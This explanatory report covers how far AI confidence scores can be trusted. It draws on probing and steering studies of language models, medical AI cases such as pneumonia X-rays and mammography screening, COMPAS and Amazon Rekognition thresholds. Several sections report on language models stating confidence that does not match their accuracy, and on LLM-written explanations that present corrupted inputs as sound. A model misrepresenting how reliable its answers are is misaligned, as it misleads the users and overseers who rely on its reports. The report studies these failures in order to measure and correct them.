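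Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to correct the model's confidence reports. They estimated the model's accuracy on each question with the probe, then steered the model until it reported roughly that figure. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in a Llama model, from 0.35 to 0.03 in a Mistral model and from 0.36 to 0.11 in a Qwen model. The method takes a lot of computation because it averages 50 confidence reports for each question. Since the steering makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, a designer could instead display the estimate directly.

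### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that make them sound too sure. After a model had answered a question wrongly and rated its confidence, they replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one and had it rate its confidence again. In some cases the rating fell sharply, even though the answer was now right. They used these cases to trace which components had contributed to the high ratings for the wrong answers.

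They found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model cut the model's preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79% in the cases they studied. Within each model, mostly the same components appeared across three sets of questions. The circuit responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was right. This resembles Kumaran's results, although the two studies used different models and methods.

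Steering these components away from high confidence reduced the ECE on questions about little-known and well-known facts from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. On MMLU, the best settings reduced the ECE by only about a third in the Qwen model and just over half in the Llama model.

Better calibration may not bring better warnings about individual answers. Zhao and colleagues report the ECE and the Brier score, but not the AUC. In the Llama model, the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE gave a worse Brier score than a slightly weaker setting (0.161 against 0.146). The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger setting probably made the model's ratings more alike. Enough steering of this kind would produce a model like the invented machine A, which gives every answer the same confidence.

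### Reading confidence with a probe

Since activations contain information about correctness, a system could display a probe's estimate instead of the model's own report. In Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B, probes had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.70 for first-token probabilities. The best probe used activations from a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The training and test questions came from the same trivia collection, which is the easiest case for a probe.

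Probes do not always discriminate better than stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts news events, and the AUC was 0.76 for both the probe and the model's stated probabilities. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. Ordinary recalibration might have corrected much of this miscalibration without access to activations.

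It is less certain how well a probe works on new kinds of question. In the forecasting experiment, the probe stayed better calibrated than the model's statements on two news sources outside its training data. On questions from Sky Sports, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.178 for the statements. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes for factual questions still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but their percentages no longer matched the model's accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness transferred poorly between sets of questions, and warns that a probe can learn features of its training task instead of anything about truth.

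One such feature is difficulty. A probe that detects hard questions will have a good AUC on a mixed set, but cannot distinguish a good attempt at a hard question from a bad one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in a model's reasoning. Once the analysis controlled for question difficulty and other simple cues, activations added little to predictions across different questions. They could still help separate two answers to the same question, so they contained more than difficulty. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) checked another possible shortcut. A program given only the words and lengths of questions and answers was barely better than chance at predicting whether a model would change its answer (AUC 0.56), so wording alone is unlikely to explain what probes detect there.

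Probes also fail on errors that a model makes consistently. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, neither the probe nor a model retrained to state the probe's estimate could detect wrong answers that the original model gave every time. Probes may also reflect a model's commitment to an answer, as stated confidence does. In *Not One Belief*, the reading of a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed with the answer the model kept during a conversation.

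### What a user can take from a self-report

These experiments give some evidence that language models can report on their internal states. When researchers changed the activations at the line break, the model's rating changed to match, so the rating depended on something the model had computed about its answer. Kumaran and colleagues see this as consistent with Anthropic's 2025 report, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. They leave open whether the process amounts to introspection in a stronger sense.

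A report can depend on an internal state and still describe it wrongly. Gemma 4 is asked to rate how likely its answer is to be right, but the state behind the rating mostly predicts whether the model will keep that answer. Based on this, Kumaran warns researchers who use models' self-reports as evidence that a report may track something other than what it appears to describe.

The same warning applies to someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is. The reply comes from the same opaque process as the answer, and so would any explanation of the confidence figure. A reply of "95%" is some evidence that the answer is right, because stated confidence predicted correctness better than chance in Kumaran's tests, though sometimes only barely. It is stronger evidence that the model would give the same answer if someone else asked.

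Probes and token probabilities measure confidence without relying on the model's own description of it, but few users can apply them. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model through a website or programming interface generally don't share. Many don't provide token probabilities either. A hospital that buys such a model has to rely on the supplier for any internal measure of confidence, but it can still test the model's stated confidence on a few hundred of its own past cases with known answers.

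## What a confidence score leaves unsaid about the reasons

A hospital that tests a model on its own past cases can learn how often decisions reported at 90% confidence are right, but not why the model made them. Computer scientists, doctors and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a well-tested score gives users the information they most need. Others think some faults stay hidden from anyone who can't follow the model's reasoning, however good the score is.

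### The case for a tested score

Efforts to make opaque systems more transparent have mostly focused on explaining the systems' decisions. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation may not show users whether the model is wrong or has too little information about a case. A doctor could learn that a cancer diagnosis rested mainly on one blood test without learning how often such diagnoses are right. A calibrated probability provides that rate and lets a hospital set a rule, such as sending a case to a doctor whenever the program's chance of error exceeds 5%.

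The paper's abstract calls uncertainty "complementary" to explanation, while its introduction calls it an "alternative". Few people would dispute the first description, but the second is more controversial. Both depend on good calibration. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a badly calibrated score gives users false information, so it can't make a system transparent.

*Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, states the same idea for medicine in its title. Many systems give an answer in every case. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

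A bolder argument starts from how doctors already work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. If doctors may rely on a drug they can't explain because they know it works, they may also rely on an opaque program whose accuracy they have tested. Choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand would then harm patients.

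The comparison with drugs also limits the argument, because evidence that a drug treats one disease doesn't justify prescribing it for another. Tests of a program likewise justify using it only for similar tasks and patients. The argument is also stronger when a doctor makes the final decision. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

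### When new cases differ from old ones

Engineers test a score on past cases, and new cases may differ from them. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as frequent false positives in a medical test, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, often because the training data include too few cases of some kind. Breast cancer is more common in older patients, for example, so a model's training data may include few young patients, and the model may make more errors on them.

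An ordinary classifier's probabilities mainly reflect how much outcomes vary among similar cases, rather than uncertainty from a lack of training examples. It might report 95% confidence for a young patient because her results resemble those of older patients, even though it has seen few young patients. Engineers can detect this second kind of uncertainty by checking whether several models disagree, and a rise in disagreement can be a sign that the patients have changed. This method can fail, since even averages of several networks were poorly calibrated on some distorted images.

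Defenders of tested scores can reply that doctors also learn from past patients. But people who understand why a method works can sometimes predict when it will stop working. If they know a risk chart relies on a particular blood test, they can stop using the chart as soon as the laboratory changes the test. People with only a score may have to wait until the errors become obvious.

### Right for the wrong reason

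A system can also usually be right, and justifiably confident, for a reason that has little to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They counted 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and X-rays there were also labelled as pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

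With such a large difference, a network can do well just by identifying where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right made the task easier, but most other parts of the image also revealed the source.

The table shows how well a network trained on X-rays from both places detected pneumonia. It reports the medical AUC, which compares X-rays with and without pneumonia.

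| X-rays used for testing | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixture than on either part, probably because telling the two places apart helped only on the mixture. Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing training patients so that 5% had pneumonia overall. When the rate was 5% in both places, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those places and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

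A check of the confidence scores could miss this fault. A hypothetical program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a 34.2% chance of pneumonia and every NIH X-ray a 1.2% chance. Both figures are below 50%, so it would always decide "no pneumonia", with 65.8% confidence at Mount Sinai and 98.8% at NIH. On new X-rays from the same places, it would be right at almost exactly those rates, so its calibration would be nearly perfect.

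The imaginary program's confidence would also separate its right decisions from its wrong ones fairly well. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Because the program always answers "no pneumonia", it is right exactly when the patient doesn't have the disease, so the AUC for its own errors is also 0.861. That is better than most of the language models described earlier, yet the program would miss every case of pneumonia.

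Testing on X-rays from another hospital can expose this kind of shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and tested it on X-rays from the NIH. Its calibration slope was 0.047, where 1 is ideal, which means that when the predicted probability rose by ten percentage points, the actual rate of pneumonia rose by only about half a point.

However, some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could then pass tests at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

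### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below average. If hospitals had used the rule to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

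Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of these patients die in intensive care but 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 95% chance of survival will match the records of this hospital and any other that treats such patients the same way, so testing it elsewhere may not reveal the problem. The prediction becomes wrong only when doctors act on it by sending these patients home.

The researchers had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler formula that gives each fact about the patient a weight. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though nobody had seen it inside them. They could have corrected that fault, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the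 networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

Their caution seems justified. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the old networks had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

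A defender of opaque systems could reply that the asthma rule was right about who would die under the usual care, which was all the data could show. The researchers needed to know who would die without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly accepts this defense. He calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

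The obvious solution is to test a system on the decision it will guide, but someone must first notice that the available data measure something else. In this case, the researchers noticed because of a readable rule. A clinical trial of the networks might have revealed the fault only after patients had died.

### Nothing to contest

The people affected by a decision have different needs than the people who use the system. Suppose a parole board keeps someone in prison because a program predicts, with 85% confidence, that they will be arrested again. The score indicates how often such predictions are right, but it gives the prisoner nothing specific to dispute.

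*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how data-entry errors can matter with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, which staff can enter incorrectly. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

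A confidence score would not reliably reveal these errors. If someone typed four previous arrests instead of one, the program has no way to detect the mistake, and its confidence score may be just as high as with the right number. A defendant who could see which facts the program had used, and how, could point out the mistake and show that it mattered.

A score can still help the person affected somewhat. Someone whose loan application a bank rejects with 55% confidence has a good reason to ask for a human review. Bhatt and colleagues also describe CLUE, a method that identifies which inputs make a model uncertain and so could draw attention to a doubtful entry. But both mainly help people who receive low-confidence decisions. When a wrong entry leads to a confident decision, the high score may make it harder for the person to convince anyone of the mistake.

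Human decision-makers don't always give their real reasons either, and may invent plausible ones afterwards. Even so, a stated reason gives the person affected something to check. If a bank says it refused a loan because of a missed payment, the applicant can show that they paid on time.

### The question the system was set

A confidence score applies only to the question the system was given. Bhatt and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues on a program that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness and severely underestimated illness among Black patients. Even if such a program's scores were perfectly calibrated for costs, they would be misleading about illness.

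Bhatt and colleagues treat the difference between costs and illness as a form of noise, which engineers could allow for with a suitable statistical model. But engineers would need to know how that difference varies across groups of patients, and they can't learn that from cost data alone.

COMPAS has a similar gap. According to Rudin, it doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves. She suspects many judges don't know this. A judge who sees a high confidence score might reasonably assume the score already reflects such an important fact.

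Some questions also depend on what people value. A program may be 95% sure that an operation would extend a patient's life, but the patient may prefer a shorter life without the operation. *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* notes that Durán and Jongsma cite value choices as a reason physicians should not blindly defer to algorithms, but it deliberately addresses only questions of knowledge.

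In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the August 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma think calibrated probabilities may be enough where doctors can rely on ample biomedical evidence. Other decisions may need what they call a "scope boundary", a notice that the system lacks something important, such as the patient's own experience. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* similarly recommends that systems report when they are more accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

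An explanation of each decision would not necessarily solve this problem. The program that predicted costs might list the facts that raised a patient's predicted costs, and a doctor could easily mistake these for signs of illness. A plain label of what the program predicts and what it leaves out would help more, and the program's makers could write one without understanding its internal workings.

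### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, meaning models simple or structured enough for people to follow. She describes a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant could easily check those facts, and a judge could see that the rules don't consider the seriousness of the current crime.

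Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find and correct problems in the data. In the later pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of random forests, a common opaque method, and about the same as the old neural networks.

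These successes all involved records with meaningful entries. An X-ray consists of pixels, which mean little on their own, and nobody has reduced a large language model to a few readable rules. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

Patients may be harmed when an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, so some critics have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even when an opaque one is more accurate. It argues that designers have reason to take this preference into account, because a highly accurate program does little good if doctors ignore it.

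Interpretable models can also contain faults that their readers overlook. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a false rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. Interpretable models can report confidence too, so where a good interpretable model exists, users can have both a score and an understanding of the decision.

Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations that engineers add to an opaque model afterwards. These explanations usually come from a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but if the two agree only 90% of the time, users can't tell which explanations to trust. Even an accurate imitation may rely on different facts from the original. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.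 Rudin argues that this didn't follow, because COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Other explanations reveal too little. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network, but not how the network used them. Rudin shows that for one photograph of a dog, the heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

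### When explanations reassure too much

Explanations can also make people trust wrong decisions, as Bansal and colleagues found with beer reviews and logic questions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in explanations written by language models. The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

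The researchers used a conventional program to forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption. They used a standard method to calculate how much each input had contributed to a forecast, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn the results into prose. The same two models then judged the forecasts with and without these explanations. In four experiments, with tasks such as estimating the size of a forecast's error and predicting how the forecast would change with different inputs, the explanations did not significantly improve the models' accuracy.

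In the fifth experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the program's inputs, making recent consumption look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

| Forecasts | Judged correctly without explanation | Judged correctly with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

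The explanations described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense, and the judges noticed only half as many of the bad forecasts. The explanations seem to have made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable. If fewer than about 18% of forecasts had corrupted inputs, this tendency would slightly raise the judges' overall accuracy, although the improvement on normal inputs was not statistically significant. Missing a bad forecast may also do far more harm than doubting a good one.

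Another experiment tested whether the content of an explanation affected the judges' confidence. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text mattered more than its content. But the differences are small, and the increase for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance.

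Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent explanations, but they haven't tested this. They recommend showing a separate warning before the explanation when a program's inputs look unusual.

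## Confidence scores in deployed systems, surveys and rules

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a score and decided how much weight to give the machine's answer. In many deployed systems, someone instead chooses a threshold in advance, and users may never see the score. The score then determines whether a user sees a warning, how many people review a case, or whether the system reports a match.

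### Marking only the clear cases

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites introduced an AI system called Vara MG. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

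The system scores how suspicious each examination looks, from 0 to 1. It uses one model tuned to miss few cancers and another tuned to raise few false alarms. The developers set a threshold for each model using older German mammograms, which leads to three possible outcomes:

- If the first model finds an examination highly unsuspicious, the radiologist's worklist shows the tag "normal". The developers aimed for about 60% of examinations.
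- If the second model finds an examination highly suspicious, which happens in about 1.5% of cases, the software shows nothing at first. If the radiologist then judges the images unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and asks the radiologist to reconsider.
- The system leaves the remaining examinations unmarked, because it is not confident about them either way.

Unlike the tool in the British mammogram experiment, this system tags clear cases, so a missing tag means that the radiologist needs to examine the case carefully. The delayed alert cannot influence the radiologist's first reading, but the "normal" tag can, because radiologists see it before they open the images. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, and suggest that this helps by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

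Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a cancer diagnosis. That is about 9% of all alerts, compared with a diagnosis in about 0.6% of all examinations. The share of correct alerts may be higher, because some of the rejected ones may also have been right. Even so, an examination that a radiologist has judged normal is probably not cancer, even when the system confidently marks it as suspicious.

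The "normal" tags were much more reliable. Radiologists found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 examinations that the system classed as normal, or about one in 5,800. But this figure includes only the cancers that radiologists found despite the system's classification. They found 1.3 per 10,000 such examinations in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. The AI group's rate may be lower because some radiologists looked less carefully at tagged images, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unmarked ones. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could also explain the lower rate.

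### What the German study cannot show

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, but not significantly so.

These estimates depend on a statistical adjustment because the researchers did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI-supported software for each examination, and they could already see the tags in the worklist. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better zoom. The researchers learned of this habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them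 and whether the system classed them as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. The adjusted figures are probably more accurate than the raw ones, and several alternative methods gave similar results. But no adjustment can correct for differences that the researchers don't know about. As a check, they ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference in detection of only 0.8%. The uncertainty range was −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check doesn't rule out a bias large enough to explain more than half of the improvement.

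Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, which is more direct evidence of a benefit. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily help patients. More than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which do not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether AI support led to fewer cancers appearing between screenings. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

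No group in the study saw a score for every examination, so the results don't show whether leaving uncertain cases unmarked works better than displaying a low score.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the system classed as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. The same division of work did best in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. Its drawback in both settings is that nobody checks the cases the machine decides.

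Use of the system has spread since the study. Vara says in *PRAIM* that 40% of Germany's screening centres use it. The German web magazine Dr. Web reports in *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* that Vara received European certification in October 2025 for software that replaces one of the radiologists as an independent second reader. The PRAIM study did not test that role, because two radiologists read every examination.

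### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their own cases by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also flagged higher-risk scans for extra scrutiny.

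The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next routine test. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse than the usual method, but it did not establish the reduction claimed in AusDoc's headline.

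Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of women without cancer received a clear result in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, the AI also reduced the number of readings in the trial by 44.2%.

This is some of the best evidence that a risk score can be useful in practice. As in the fact-checking experiment, the score was mainly used to sort cases, here to decide how many radiologists read each examination. But the trial tested the sorting and the flags together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists.

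The results also depend on where a hospital sets the threshold. If radiologists double-read every examination that scores 8 or more, they will save less time but may catch more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving in work is a setting the operator chooses rather than a property of the technology. It also suggests that whether AI raises or lowers recalls depends on the threshold and on how a clinic settles disagreements.

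### Missed cancers with low scores

Sorting by score works badly for patients whose cancers receive low scores. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women who had previously had breast surgery or had small metal clips left by a biopsy. Eighteen of them learned they had cancer after a screening examination had seemed clear. The AI tool had given a low risk score to eight of those examinations, an intermediate score to nine and an elevated score to one.

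Even the higher scores were often misleading. In seven of the ten examinations with an intermediate or elevated score, the tool had marked a different part of the breast from the one where doctors later found the cancer.

Eighteen cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they were unusually hard cases because radiologists had missed all of them. But these are the patients who most need a second opinion, and the machine was of little help for most of them.

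### What a similarity score means

People can easily misread the thresholds used in police face recognition. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page by Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains how the company's Rekognition system compares faces. The program finds the face in a photograph, turns it upright and converts it into a list of numbers. It does the same for the photographs in a database, then calculates a similarity score between the first list and each of the others. The user sets a threshold, and the program reports any pair that scores at least that high as a possible match.

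A similarity score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how many photographs the program searches and whether the person is in the database.

Snow (2018), a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the organisation's test of Rekognition in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU used the program to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, keeping the default threshold of 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people whom police had arrested, at similarity scores of at least 80%. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour.

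The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, and the program made only one false match in roughly every 478,000 comparisons. It still matched about one member in 19 with a stranger, because it compared each member with 25,000 people. At the same error rate, a search of a million photographs would produce about two false matches for each person searched for.

The share of reported matches that are right is roughly

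```
share right = (p × t) / (p × t + N × f)
```

where p is the chance that the person is in the database, t is the chance that the program finds them if they are, N is the number of photographs and f is the chance of a false match in one comparison. The table uses the ACLU's false-match rate for f and assumes that t is 90%.

| Chance that the person is in the database | 25,000 photographs | 1 million photographs |
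|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold is the same in every cell. A police officer who sees only the similarity score cannot tell which cell applies. The false-match rate may also be higher for blurred security-camera images than for the public photographs the ACLU used.

### The dispute over Amazon's threshold

Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that a spokesperson called 80% acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but said the company advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's artificial intelligence services, recommended 99% in a blog post excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Amazon also repeated the test with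 a larger set of photographs and reported no false matches at 99%.

Amazon's test suggests that a higher threshold can remove most false matches, at least for photographs of this kind. But the company tested its own product. Raising the threshold also makes the program miss more genuine matches, and a count of false matches doesn't show how many it missed.

The ACLU answered that the software did not require users to state their purpose and set the same 80% default for everyone. ACLU lawyers also noted that Amazon's own website showed an 80% threshold for verifying a user's identity by their face. According to the ACLU of Northern California, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, published instructions in June 2017 for searching arrest photographs with a threshold of 85%.

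*About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes what happened next. The news site Gizmodo reported that police in Washington County used no minimum threshold. Their system returned the five closest faces for each search, however low the scores were. If the five are different people, at least four must be wrong matches. Amazon at first defended the practice, saying that officers reviewed every lead and were willing to accept lower confidence to get more leads. It then published guidelines that again told police to use a 99% threshold whenever they identified someone.

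A list of five leads can be useful to an investigator who treats them only as leads. But without a minimum threshold, the search always returns candidates, even if the person is not in the database. POGO compares this with a police line-up, where good practice is to warn the witness that the suspect may not be there, so that the witness doesn't just choose the closest face.

AWS still recommends a 99% similarity threshold where accuracy is important. It says that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match, and that police should use the software only to narrow the possibilities for a person to review.

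### How much human review can catch

Amazon's advice relies on people to catch the remaining false matches. But the program selects the faces that look most alike, so a person is likely to find its false matches harder to reject than a random stranger's photograph. AWS cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as showing that even older programs could outperform people at recognising faces. If so, having a person compare the same two photographs may catch few of the false matches.

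Other evidence should help more. Phone records can place a suspect in another city, however similar the two faces are. Wood therefore advises police to treat a match as one input among several. This works only if investigators look for such evidence before the match convinces them. In the experiments on misleading labels, people often accepted wrong answers that came with high confidence.

Designers must also decide which cases people review. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes a tool that sends human reviewers either every result below a confidence threshold the customer chooses or a random sample of results. If a company uses only the threshold, reviewers see the results with the lowest confidence but miss any errors the program makes with high confidence. A random sample includes some easy cases that waste reviewers' time, but it can reveal confident errors and show whether the scores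 still match the program's accuracy. A company that can afford both methods therefore has good reason to combine them.

### When people check a chatbot's answers

People who use language models at home or at work usually have to decide which answers to check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. The online survey ran between December 2024 and January 2025 and used mostly open questions. Five participants had never used a language model. Of the rest, 38% said they always checked the answers they got, 51% said they checked some and 11% said they never did.

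About a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the consequences of a mistake. They checked facts for a university essay or for work but accepted answers to everyday questions. Some also considered whether an answer seemed wrong or unclear.

This is close to how an ideal user would decide. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile whenever

```
(1 − c) × L > k
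```

where c is the chance that the answer is right, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes. If a mistake would waste an hour, the user should check any answer that is less than about 92% likely to be right. If it would waste only six minutes, the user should check only answers below about 17%. If it would waste 100 hours, they should check anything below 99.9%.

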